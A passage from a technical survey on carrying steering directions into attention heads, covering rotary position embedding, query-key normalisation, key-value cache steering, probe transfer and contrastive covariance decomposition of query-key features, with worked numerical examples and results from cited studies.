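The proof requires that every key receive the same vector and that no operation between the addition and the dot product treat the keys differently. Rotary position embedding breaks the second condition, and steering often breaks the first. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, add their vector only to tokens after the user's prompt. This shifts the keys of those later tokens but not the prompt's keys, which changes how attention divides between the two groups.

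### Rotary position embedding

Without position information, a head's score for a token would be the same wherever that token stood. Rotary position embedding supplies the information by rotating queries and keys. It splits the d_head coordinates into pairs, treats each pair as a plane, and turns the part of the vector in plane f by an angle proportional to the token's position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the usual angle per token as

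θ_f = 10,000^(−2f / d_head), for f = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1

The first plane turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token. In a head with 128 dimensions, the last plane turns by 0.000115 radians per token and completes a full circle in about 54,000 tokens.

Write R_i for all the rotations at position i together. The score becomes

s_ij = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d_head = q_i · (R_{j−i} k_j) / √d_head

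The second form holds because rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the two positions remains.

Torop and colleagues leave rotary embedding out of their proofs and state that the arguments extend to it with minor modifications. This is correct for queries. If u is added before the rotation, the formula for the ratio of weights still holds with R_{j−i} k_j in place of k_j and R_{m−i} k_m in place of k_m. The effect of u on a token's attention score then depends on the token's distance from the query as well as its key.

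For keys, the result depends on where c is added. After the rotation, the score is

(R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j + c) / √d_head

and the new term, (R_i q_i) · c / √d_head, is the same for every token j. It cancels as before. If c is added before the rotation, the score is instead

q_i · R_{j−i}(k_j + c) / √d_head

and the new term, q_i · (R_{j−i} c) / √d_head, depends on the distance between the tokens. Softmax cannot cancel it.

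Suppose a head has a single plane that turns one radian per token, the query is (1, 0), and a shift of (1, 0) is added to every key, and ignore the division by √d_head. If the shift is added before the rotation, it changes each score by the cosine of the distance in radians, which is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.42 at distance 2. Three tokens at these distances that had equal weights would now have 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13. A shift added after the rotation changes all three scores by the same amount, so the weights stay at one third each.

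This derivation uses only the definition of the rotation. *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term* (苏剑林 [Su Jianlin], 2023) confirms the result. A key bias cancels in attention without rotary embedding but not in attention with it, because the rotation makes the bias term depend on the query and key positions.

The distinction matters for DISCO because Torop and colleagues define a key as the attention input multiplied by W_K, before rotation. They steered LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which both use rotary embedding, so adding the same vector to every one of these keys would change attention in those models. That effect also weakens their claim that steering the attention input is equivalent to steering queries and values by the same amount, because a vector added to the attention input also shifts the keys before rotation. The equivalence is exact only if that key shift has no effect.

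### How much of a uniform key shift survives

The effect of the shift depends on which planes it occupies. The table gives the cosine for a query and a shift that point the same way within one plane of a 128-dimensional head. If the values in a row are nearly equal, the term barely changes with distance.

| Plane | Radians per token | Distance 1 | Distance 10 | Distance 100 | Distance 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
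| First | 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Thirty-third | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.84 |
| Last | 0.000115 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A shift in the last plane adds almost the same amount to every score in a text of 1,000 tokens, so softmax cancels nearly all of it. A shift in the first plane adds an amount that changes from one token to the next, so it raises attention at some distances relative to others. Some models leave part of the head space unrotated, and a shift in that part adds exactly the same amount to every score, so softmax cancels it completely.

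Trained heads already rely on such distance terms. *TriAttention* (2026) shows that when a head's unrotated queries and keys cluster tightly around fixed centres, its scores are approximately a sum of cosines of the distance. The centres alone then predict whether the head attends more to near or distant tokens. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) found heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose queries and keys hardly vary between tokens, so each score depends almost entirely on distance. Adding c to every key moves the centre of the keys and so changes which distances the head attends to most.

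Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied the effect in a model small enough to analyse fully. They trained a single rotary head to copy the token one, two or three places back. A component common to all tokens made up between 68% and 86% of the average squared length of its queries and keys. With no common direction, the share would have been 1.6%. In the heads trained to look two or three places back, this component alone produced scores that peaked at exactly the right distance.

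苏剑林 tested common shifts by training two versions of a language model on texts of 512 tokens, one with learned biases on its queries and keys and one without. At that length, their token-prediction accuracy was almost the same, 52.75% with biases and 52.37% without. At 4,096 tokens, it was 39.55% with biases and 17.87% without. He later added a note that the results at longer lengths were somewhat unstable. The biases were also present throughout training, unlike a vector added to a finished model.

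Adding the same vector c to every key changes how a query's attention weights vary with distance. Because every token receives the same shift, it can't pick out the tokens that express a concept, even if c is an excellent direction for detecting that concept in the keys.

### Normalised queries and keys

Some recent models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, apply RMSNorm to each head's query and key separately, between projection and rotation, with a learned gain for each coordinate. This query-key normalisation keeps scores from growing too large during training. The gains determine the maximum possible size of a score. If every gain is 1, each query and key has length √d_head, so no score can exceed √d_head in size, or about 11.3 in a head with 128 dimensions.

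A shift added before normalisation is distorted in the same way as a vector added to the residual stream. It moves a long query less than a short one, and its effect levels off at high strength. A shift added after normalisation keeps its full length, but the resulting query may be longer than any the head received in training.

Normalisation also prevents a uniform key shift from cancelling, even without rotation. Take a two-dimensional head with gains of 1, the query (0, 1) and the keys (3, 0) and (0, 1), again leaving out the division by √d_head. Normalisation turns the keys into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), with scores of 0 and 1.41. Adding (0, 1) to both raw keys gives (3, 1) and (0, 2), which normalise to (1.34, 0.45) and (0, 1.41). The first score rises to 0.45, but the second stays at 1.41 because the shift changes only that key's length, which normalisation removes.

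In a model with both steps, the effect of adding one vector to every key therefore depends on the point at which it enters:

| Point of addition | What the change in a token's score depends on, for a given query | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | The token's own key and its distance | No |
| Between normalisation and rotation | The token's distance | Only in planes that do not rotate |
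| After rotation | Nothing that differs between tokens | Yes |

A direction from the residual stream always enters at the first of these points, because it reaches the key through W_K. A vector computed from a head's keys could enter at any of them, but the researcher should add it at the point where they measured it, because its length and angle may mean something different elsewhere.

### Shifting keys at chosen tokens

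If only some keys receive the shift, the added term is zero for the others and nothing cancels. Let d_j be the change in token j's score. The new weights, in the form given by *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026), are

A′_ij = A_ij exp(d_j) / Σ_m A_im exp(d_m)

If three tokens have equal attention weights, raising one token's score by 1 increases its weight to 0.58 and reduces the other two to 0.21 each. The ratio between the weights of any two unedited tokens stays the same. A token with 1% of the attention rises to 2.7% if its score increases by 1 and to 60% if it increases by 5. Methods that highlight a chosen passage by editing its keys use this effect.

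Shifting one token's key can raise the attention that token receives from some later tokens and lower it from others, depending on their queries. The same shift can also have opposite effects in different heads that share the key.

### Editing the cache once

The key-value cache is a convenient place for such edits. As a language model generates text, this cache stores the keys and values of all the tokens processed so far, so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. Editing an entry affects every later token that attends to it.

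Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used the cache to make models reason step by step. Their method has four stages:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts, each with a few worked examples followed by a question. In the positive prompt the examples included reasoning steps, mostly generated by the larger model GPT-4o. In the negative prompt they contained only the final answers.
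2. They recorded the keys and values at the last token of each prompt, subtracted negative from positive and averaged over the pairs. This produced one key vector and one value vector for each head in each layer.
3. The model read a new prompt and filled its cache. They then added the key vectors, multiplied by a coefficient c^k, and the value vectors, multiplied by c^v, at a single token in all layers.
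4. The model generated its answer with no further intervention.

The edit worked best at a token with the same role as the one used for extraction, typically the last token of the template that opens the model's reply. Belitsky and colleagues argue that cached edits are more stable than repeated steering of the residual stream. A vector added to the stream passes through all later layers and may build up as the text grows, whereas the model does not process a cached token again.

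The experiments covered six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. The table gives the results when each model always chose its most probable next token. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Models that improved | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 6 of 6 | +2.6 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 5 of 6 | +1.6 points |
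| CommonsenseQA | 5 of 6 | +1.0 point |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 4 of 6 | +0.1 point |

Four of the 24 scores fell, although Belitsky and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. With random sampling, 14 rose and 10 fell. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did about as well as cache steering, which scored higher in 13 cases and lower in 11. Steering the residual stream scored lower than cache steering in 19 of 24 cases. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, cache steering raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 66.2% to 73.6% on part of the MATH test.

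The change in behaviour was clearer than the gain in accuracy. Answers became 1.8 to 4 times as long on average. In a 20-question test, vectors built from different reasoning styles also changed the form of the answers. A 360-million-parameter model followed the intended style in 95% of its answers when that style was numbered steps, but in only 15% when it was annotated deductions.

The keys' contribution to this is uncertain. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed little as c^k went from 0 to 0.4, with a best score of 56.4% at 0.3. In a separate sweep, the best coefficient for the value edit was 6, twenty times larger. Since removing the key edit made little difference, the value edit probably accounted for most of the effect in that model.

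The key and value edits can still reinforce each other. If a later token gives the edited token 5% of its attention, the head's output receives 5% of the value shift. A key shift that raises the edited token's score by 1 increases that share to 12.5%, so the same value shift has 2.5 times the effect.

### When key edits break the text

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, reports a much worse outcome for keys. The paper is mainly about storing facts as precomputed cache entries so that a model can use them without rereading the text, but Pustovit also tried to change the model's style. He subtracted the cache of careless code examples from the cache of careful ones and added the difference to a new cache. When the difference included the keys, coherence (the share of outputs with valid syntax) fell to 27% at a strength of 1.

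Editing only the values left coherence at 100% at the same strength in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a strength of 2, the value edit raised Qwen's score for defensive coding, such as checking inputs and handling errors, from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Asking for such code in the prompt gave a score of 3.67. At a strength of 3, Qwen's coherence fell to 20%, while Llama's stayed at 100%.

Pustovit attributes the difference to rotary embedding. The model rotates keys according to position but doesn't rotate values, so combining keys from different positions mixes vectors that have been rotated by different angles. For example, suppose two tokens at positions 0 and 3 have the same key, (1, 0), in the fastest-rotating plane before rotation. After rotation, the keys are (1, 0) and (−0.99, 0.14). Their difference has length 2 and comes entirely from position. In the slowest-rotating plane, the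 same gap in position would produce a difference of length 0.0003.

But rotation causes no such error if the positions match. For two keys a and b at position j, R_j a − R_j b = R_j (a − b), which is the unrotated difference rotated correctly for that position. Adding it to a third key at position j is equivalent to adding a − b before rotation. Pustovit's explanation therefore applies only if his procedure combined keys from different positions, which is unclear from his description of the key edit. A similar mismatch could have affected Belitsky and colleagues' key vectors if their software stored keys after rotation, as is common, because their positive prompts contain extra reasoning steps and so the last token comes later than in the negative prompts.

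Another possible cause is that a head's output responds differently to key shifts than to value shifts. With the attention weights held fixed, doubling a value shift doubles the change in the output. A key shift multiplies the ratio of two attention weights by some factor, and doubling the shift squares that factor. A strength that is harmless for values may therefore leave most of the context with almost no weight when applied to keys. Belitsky and colleagues saw no collapse, but in that test they edited the keys of only one token, with a coefficient of at most 0.4.

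The 27% figure is also weak evidence. Pustovit reports it in one sentence, without naming the model or the number of outputs, and does not make clear whether he edited the keys alone or together with the values. One could test his explanation directly by undoing the rotation of each key, doing the arithmetic, and rotating the result to the position of the token being edited. If coherence recovered at the same edit strength, mismatched rotations would be the likely cause; otherwise, the strength of the edit or the direction itself would be a better explanation.

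## Ways of carrying a direction into head space

To use a residual-stream direction inside a head, a researcher can pass it through the model's weights, compute a new direction from the head's queries or keys, or fit a map between recorded activations. The first two methods give identical vectors in one case but can give very different ones in others.

### Passing it through the weights

This procedure needs the direction r, the layer's gain γ, the head's W_Q or W_K, and a sample of residual-stream vectors from prompts like those the researcher plans to steer.

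1. For each sampled vector x, apply the RMSNorm derivative to r, which gives γ ⊙ (r − (x̂ · r) x̂) / RMS(x).
2. Average the results over the sample to get a single vector r̄.
3. Multiply r̄ by W_Q for queries or by W_K for keys.

The output is the carried direction, which is the average change in the query or key (before rotation) per unit of α. Queries and keys may need different samples, because only the queries at steered tokens matter, while the keys of all the tokens they attend to can matter.

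The weakness of this method is that it averages shifts that can differ between tokens. In the four-dimensional example above, steering moved the keys of two tokens by (−0.283, 0.424) and (0.283, 0.424). Their average is (0, 0.424), which is 34 degrees away from both, so neither key moves in the carried direction. The cosine between each token's shift and the average is worth recording, because a low typical value means that no single vector describes the effect.

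A common shortcut skips the derivative and uses W_Q (γ ⊙ r) or W_K (γ ⊙ r). Cheng and colleagues similarly carry a steering vector through a head's value-output path by multiplying it by the gain and then by the head's value-output matrix. Normalisation contributes only a positive factor for each token, so the resulting vector does not depend on the prompt.

The same holds for keys. At any strength, the shortcut gives the direction of what steering adds to a key, but it leaves out the rescaling of the old key. The derivative includes the rescaling but is accurate only at low strength.

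### Re-estimating it in the head

Re-estimation requires the examples with and without the concept, and access to the head's queries or keys while the model runs. It does not use r.

1. Run the model on every example and record the head's query or key at a chosen token, usually the last, before rotation.
2. Compute the mean difference of the recorded vectors.

The output is the re-estimated direction. Luo and colleagues report that researchers typically obtain query-space steering vectors this way. One pass over the examples covers every head, including all 1,024 query heads of LLaMA 3.1 8B. On that model, Torop and colleagues needed 15 seconds to two and a half minutes per dataset on a single graphics card.

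Subtracting two averages always produces a vector, even if the head carries no trace of the concept. With independent examples, the expected squared length of the sampling error is

tr(Σ⁺) / N⁺ + tr(Σ⁻) / N⁻

where tr(Σ⁺) and tr(Σ⁻) are the total variances of the queries or keys in the two sets. Torop and colleagues had only 70 training questions for one of their concepts. They steered the heads whose directions best classified held-out examples, which screens out heads where the difference is mostly noise. It doesn't screen out confounds. If the examples with the concept are also longer, the direction may track length, and it may have little to do with r.

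### When the two directions are identical

Suppose the researcher computes the mean difference at the attention input n(x). Write ⟨·⟩⁺ and ⟨·⟩⁻ for averages over the examples with and without the concept. The mean difference of the head's queries is then

⟨W_Q n(x)⟩⁺ − ⟨W_Q n(x)⟩⁻ = W_Q (⟨n(x)⟩⁺ − ⟨n(x)⟩⁻)

The equality holds because W_Q is the same for every example, so it factors out of both averages. If the head adds a learned bias to its queries, the bias appears in both averages and cancels in the difference. A mean difference taken at the attention input and multiplied by W_Q is therefore exactly the mean difference of the unrotated queries, provided both use the same examples and token positions. The same argument works for keys and values.

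Torop and colleagues use this identity to prove the second proposition behind DISCO. Let z be the mean difference at a layer's attention input. Adding αz there shifts each head's queries by α W_Q z and its values by α W_V z, where W_Q z and W_V z are the head's own mean-difference vectors. Steering the attention input at strength α is therefore equivalent to steering the queries and values of every head in the layer at strength α, whereas steering in head space allows a separate strength for each.

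The accompanying key shift makes this equivalence inexact in models with rotary embedding. But the link between the query and value strengths remains, because it depends only on the projections.

Queries can be steered much more strongly than values. For three of their four datasets, Torop and colleagues searched for the largest strength at which no more than 3% of responses became ungrammatical or incoherent. For the fourth, TruthfulQA, they used the best-scoring strength. In all 16 comparisons, the selected strength for queries was three to eight times that for values, while the strength for the attention input was close to that for values. Steering the input is therefore limited to strengths well below what the queries can tolerate.

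Steering queries and values with separate strengths helped most when the researchers promoted corrigibility, which here means a willingness to accept changes to the model's goals. On a scale from 1 to 4, steering the attention input raised the score from 1.94 to 2.99 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 1.56 to 3.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering queries and values separately raised it to 3.49 and 3.61, respectively. Steering only selected heads contributed to these higher scores, but separate strengths beat input steering even when applied to all heads.

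Setting the strengths separately did not always help. On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, 90.5% of Gemma's answers were both true and informative with input steering, compared with 86.4% with separate strengths. Equal strengths are a special case of separate ones, so a full search over separate strengths should have done at least as well as input steering on the validation data, apart from the effect of the key shift. But Torop and colleagues tried only ten pairs of strengths for this test, all in the same ratio.

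### What breaks the equality

Most published directions come from the raw stream, often from another layer, and the identity does not cover them.

Normalisation comes between the raw stream and the projection. If all examples had the same RMS, c, the mean difference at the attention input would be γ ⊙ r / c, and the shortcut would match the re-estimated direction up to scale. When lengths differ, longer vectors count for more in the raw averages but not in the normalised ones. Take two examples with the concept, (3, 0) and (0, 1), and two without it, (1, 0) and (2, 1). Both pairs average (1.5, 0.5), so r is zero. After normalisation with gains of 1, the averages are (0.71, 0.71) and (1.34, 0.32), so the head may well separate the two sets. The effect of differing lengths should be small for last-token directions in LLaMA 3.1 8B, because lengths varied little in the measurements described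 earlier.

Even with equal lengths, the derivative gives a different vector because it removes the component of r along each x. It describes how queries change when x moves slightly along r, while the re-estimated direction describes how queries differ between the two sets of examples.

Intervening layers also change the direction. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the mean difference at a later layer equals the earlier mean difference plus the mean difference of what the blocks in between added. This added difference can be large. If the original examples are available, the simplest remedy is to recompute the mean difference at the input to the head's layer.

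Token position is a problem mainly for keys, because a head attends to keys throughout the prompt, while a direction measured at the last token describes that token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested last-token directions on other tokens in the residual streams of three models. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score, instead of scoring only the last token, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Taking a maximum can itself add noise, so the change of position may not explain the whole loss.

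The equality fails if the software records queries or keys after rotary embedding and the chosen tokens are at different positions, the same mismatch discussed for cache edits. Averaging then shrinks some parts of the direction far more than others. If a vector in the fastest-turning plane is the same at six consecutive positions before rotation, its rotated copies average to only 5% of its length, while a vector in the slowest plane loses almost nothing. Recording before rotation avoids this. In models that normalise queries and keys after projection, the equality holds only for the raw projections, because normalisation is nonlinear.

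### Fitting a map

Sometimes no known matrix connects the space where the researcher found the direction to the space where it is needed. The two spaces may be in different models, or in layers separated by several nonlinear blocks. The researcher can then estimate a map from paired activations. This requires a direction δ in the source space A and a large set of texts, which don't need concept labels.

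1. Run the same texts through both places and record the pairs h_A and h_B.
2. Fit a matrix M and an offset b so that M h_A + b predicts h_B. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M. An alternative, orthogonal Procrustes, restricts M to a rotation or, if the dimensions differ, to its nearest equivalent.
3. Multiply δ by M. The offset cancels because δ is a difference between two activations.
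4. Rescale the result, since the two spaces may use very different units.

The output is a direction in the target space, which can be wrong even if the map predicts most activations well, because the texts used to fit the map may hardly vary along the concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between the residual streams of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using 12,800 neutral texts. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in held-out neutral text but only 13% to 47% in texts about truthfulness or sentiment. A mean-difference direction carried into another model had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of that model's own mean-difference direction. Some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from real differences between the models.

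A fitted map is redundant within one layer. W_Q already maps the attention input to the queries exactly, and regression can at best recover it. Regression from the raw stream to the queries gives the best linear approximation to normalisation followed by W_Q. If the stream vectors were Gaussian and the data unlimited, this approximation would equal W_Q times the averaged derivative of normalisation, so the fit would reproduce the carried direction.

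A rotation describes the map into a head even less well. The equivalent of a rotation from 4,096 to 128 dimensions preserves length along 128 perpendicular directions and discards the rest, while W_Q usually stretches some directions more than others. There is no reason to expect a rotation even between two heads of equal size, because angles between raw keys are largely arbitrary, as noted earlier.

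### Why probes transform the other way

A steering direction is a displacement, so it moves forward through W_K with the activations. A probe is a rule for scoring activations. If u is a probe on a head's keys, then

u · k = u · W_K n(x) = (W_Kᵀ u) · n(x)

Reading the keys with any key-space probe u gives exactly the same result as reading the attention input with W_Kᵀ u.

The reverse is not true. A probe w on the attention input has an exact counterpart u only if W_Kᵀ u = w, which requires w to lie in the row space of W_K, the set of all combinations of its rows. That space has at most d_head dimensions. If w lies partly outside it, the keys lack some of the information that w uses. When the rows of W_K are linearly independent, the closest match in the ordinary least-squares sense is

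u = (W_K W_Kᵀ)⁻¹ W_K w

Suppose a head's key matrix W_K doubles the first of four residual-stream coordinates, halves the second and drops the other two. The exact counterpart of the probe w = (1, 1, 0, 0) is then u = (0.5, 2), because the probe's weights must compensate for the scaling of the keys. Multiplying w by W_K, as if it were a steering direction, scales its components in the same way as the keys and gives (2, 0.5), which is 62 degrees from u. Changing w to (1, 1, 1, 0) leaves u unchanged because the keys contain nothing from the third coordinate.

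The least-squares formula treats all directions in the attention input as equally important. To match the scores on real text, one can weight the fit by C, the covariance of the attention inputs:

u = (W_K C W_Kᵀ)⁻¹ W_K C w

This agrees with the rule Sadeghi and Becker use to carry probes between models. They fit a reverse map from the target to the source and multiply the probe by the map's transpose. Their carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. But when labelled examples are available, training a new probe on the keys is simpler.

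A probe on the raw stream also needs each of its weights divided by the corresponding gain. This gives a probe on n(x) whose score is the original score divided by RMS(x). The sign stays the same, so a cutoff of zero still works, but any other cutoff would have to vary from token to token.

### Whether the best probe is the best steering direction

The choice of vector matters as well as the choice of map. The invented example in the first section, where a probe detected truth better than the mean difference but changed a statement less cleanly, has a close parallel in real models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of residual-stream directions:

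w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, pooled over the two classes. At very large λ, w_λ points along the mean difference. As λ falls, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, which usually gives a better probe. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

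They measured probing performance by AUROC. They measured steering for truthfulness by the change in the margin between the true answer and the best false one, and steering for sentiment by the change in the odds of positive over negative words. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

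At their main layer, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models for the two concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay further toward the mean difference than the best probes. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had almost no steering effect. In 55 of those 59, the range of near-best steering directions did not overlap the range of near-best probes.

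How much steering effect this loses depends on the concept. For truthfulness at the main layer, the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. But that advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and steering texts matched. The general separation is therefore better established than any particular best value of λ.

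Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of the push along Δμ. A direction's effect is then proportional to the strength of the push times the direction's cosine with Δμ. At the probe end, that cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46. With the side effect held fixed, the push there could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ, which is too little to make up for the low cosine.

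These experiments used probes computed from a formula, which can differ from trained probes, and did not steer any head directly. The results still support carrying a mean difference into a head when the aim is to change behaviour. If only a probe is available, carrying it over faithfully would at best preserve its detection score and would not make it a good steering direction.

### Two checks before testing behaviour

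The share of its length that a direction retains in head space shows whether the head responds to it. For keys, this share is ‖W_K r̄‖ / ‖r̄‖, with r̄ taken after normalisation. This ratio means little alone, so one divides it by the root-mean-square value for random directions. That root-mean-square value is the square root of the baseline given earlier, with W_K in place of G_K because r̄ already includes the gain. If a typical random direction retains 18% of its length, a direction that retains 45% retains about 2.5 times as much.

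Random directions are an easy baseline to beat because W_K may preserve length better throughout the region where real activations lie. A stricter baseline comes from shuffling the concept labels, recomputing the mean difference at the attention input, and measuring how much of its length remains after W_K is applied. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of retained length for differences unrelated to the concept.

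The cosine between the carried and re-estimated directions then shows whether the head's queries or keys differ along the vector the weights predict. If both directions start from a mean difference at the attention input, the cosine must be 1, and any other value points to a code error, a rotation or an extra normalisation step. For a direction from the raw stream, the cosine measures the combined effect of everything that makes the two directions differ.

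Random vectors in 128 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.09, although uneven variance in real queries and keys can make this larger. Noise also limits how high the cosine between the carried and re-estimated directions can go. Comparing directions re-estimated from two halves of the examples gives an idea of that limit. Using separate examples for the carried and re-estimated directions prevents shared noise from raising their cosine, but a confound present in both sets of examples would still raise it.

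A low cosine does not prove failure. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) compare the average shift from their trained attention adapters with the mean-difference direction for the same concept. They note that a low cosine shows disagreement with that direction but does not rule out another fixed direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested how well cosines predict effects by carrying a direction for "unknown" between the residual streams of their three models. They measured how often it made the target model say that it did not know the answer to questions it had earlier answered wrongly and inconsistently.

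| Source and target | Cosine with the target's own direction | Share of the own direction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Gemma | −0.36 | 40% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.24 | 30% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.29 | 32% |
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.35 | 40% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.54 | 79% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.56 | 57% |

Higher positive cosines mostly went with larger effects, but the vector carried from Qwen to Gemma raised the rate of "don't know" answers by 7 percentage points even though it pointed partly away from Gemma's own direction. A random direction with the same side effect raised the rate by 1 point.

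For queries, a closer check compares how the two vectors affect attention. If c is the carried direction, e the re-estimated one, and k_j the key of token j, the correlation between c · k_j and e · k_j over the tokens in a prompt shows whether c and e redirect attention in the same way. Adding the same amount to every token's score changes neither the correlation nor the softmax output, and the correlation doesn't depend on how the head space is stretched. In a model with rotary embedding, the keys first need to be rotated to their positions relative to the query.

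## Finding the subspace in which queries and keys match

Carrying a direction into a head, or re-estimating it there, gives a single vector on either the query or the key side. But a feature may occupy several dimensions of head space, and it may raise attention to tokens that carry a different feature. Several methods therefore start from the head and look for query and key directions that match each other.

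### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare query-key pairs in which a chosen feature matches with pairs in which it doesn't. Suppose a prompt lists fruits and animals and then asks for the fruits. The last token's query matches the keys of the fruits in category but not the keys of the animals. The method has four steps:

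1. For each query q, choose a key k⁺ that matches it on the feature and a key k⁻ that does not, and keep everything else as similar as possible.
2. Average the products of query and key coordinates over many examples, which gives two matrices with d_head rows and columns, C⁺ = ⟨q k⁺ᵀ⟩ and C⁻ = ⟨q k⁻ᵀ⟩.
3. Subtract them to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Anything that affects both kinds of pair equally cancels.
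4. Apply a singular value decomposition, ΔC = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_mᵀ, and keep the fewest components that account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values.

The number of components kept is the estimated rank of the feature. The u vectors span the feature's subspace in the queries, and the v vectors span its subspace in the keys. The procedure needs no training, but the researcher must know in advance which feature to look for.

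For example, suppose a head has two-dimensional queries (z, w) and keys (2z′, w′). Here z and z′ are the values of the feature in the query and the key, either +1 or −1, and w and w′ are independent values of something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates is 2 in matching pairs, where z′ = z, and −2 in mismatching pairs, where z′ = −z. All other products average to zero. ΔC therefore has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 1, with u = v = (1, 0).

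A large singular value does not by itself show that the feature affects attention, because ΔC records which coordinates vary together, while the score is a dot product. The link between them is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

⟨q · k⁺⟩ − ⟨q · k⁻⟩ = tr(ΔC) = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · v_m)

The trace of ΔC, divided by √d_head, is the average gap in score between matching and mismatching pairs. If the keys in the example were (w′, 2z′), ΔC would still have a singular value of 4, but u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) would be perpendicular, so a match would not change the average score. Stretching the key space and adjusting the queries to compensate leaves the trace unchanged, but it can change the singular values and therefore the number of components needed to reach the 99% threshold. In a model with rotary embedding, the trace gives this gap only if the queries and keys are recorded after rotation.

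### Recovering features of known rank

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single heads on a retrieval task with features they had designed. Each input contained 16 vectors, each with a class label and two hidden codes of r₁ and r₂ dimensions. A separate query vector shared both codes with one of the 16, and the head had to attend to that vector and output its label. The codes were embedded in the query vector with different random matrices than in the 16 vectors, so the head had to learn to align them. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and each code had between 2 and 12.

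The method recovered the ranks of both codes, r₁ and r₂, as long as their sum was less than the head dimension, d_head. The researchers then swapped the components of two keys within the recovered key subspaces. Swapping both codes between the correct token and another token moved all the attention to the other token across 51,200 test inputs. Swapping components in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when r₁ + r₂ was close to d_head and the swap covered almost the whole key.

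When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping directions (superposition), and the estimated ranks were wrong. It is not known how often this happens in real heads. When the head had enough dimensions, it often split a code into its independent coordinates, which are smaller units than the researchers had defined. A recovered subspace therefore reflects the contrast the researcher chose, which may not match the units the head uses.

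### Categories and bindings in language models

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. To study categories, they wrote 2,000 prompts that listed items of several kinds and then asked for one kind. They selected the three heads whose attention most favoured the requested items. In Llama, ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), so together the categories spanned five dimensions. In 1,000 test prompts, swapping these five coordinates between keys moved attention from a requested item to an unrequested one much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. Some attention stayed on the requested item, which suggests these heads also use other features.

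The second test concerned binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. The prompt listed nine pairs, starting with the hat in box O and the jam in box Z, and ended with a question about which box held the jam. The model could find the answer by order (jam belongs to the second pair) or by the identity of the word "jam". The researchers kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They isolated order by contrasting the correct box with the other boxes while always asking about the same object. They isolated identity by contrasting the correct box with the same box in a copy of the prompt that had "pen" in place of "jam".

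Order usually occupied two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, exchanging both moved most of it, and exchanging random subspaces had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for objects absent from the prompts used to find it. But later pairs are also at later positions in the prompt, so this subspace may partly encode position.

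These ranks matter for transfer because a mean difference is a single vector, which could capture all of a category feature but at most one of the nine or ten dimensions that encode identity.

Since an attention score is linear in the query, one can also use the subspaces to split the query into an order component, an identity component and a remainder, and calculate how much each contributes to every token's score. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever component one removes first. In Lee and colleagues' example, identity contributed more than order, though its subspace is also larger, and part of the scores remained unexplained.

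### Scores as sums over pairs of features

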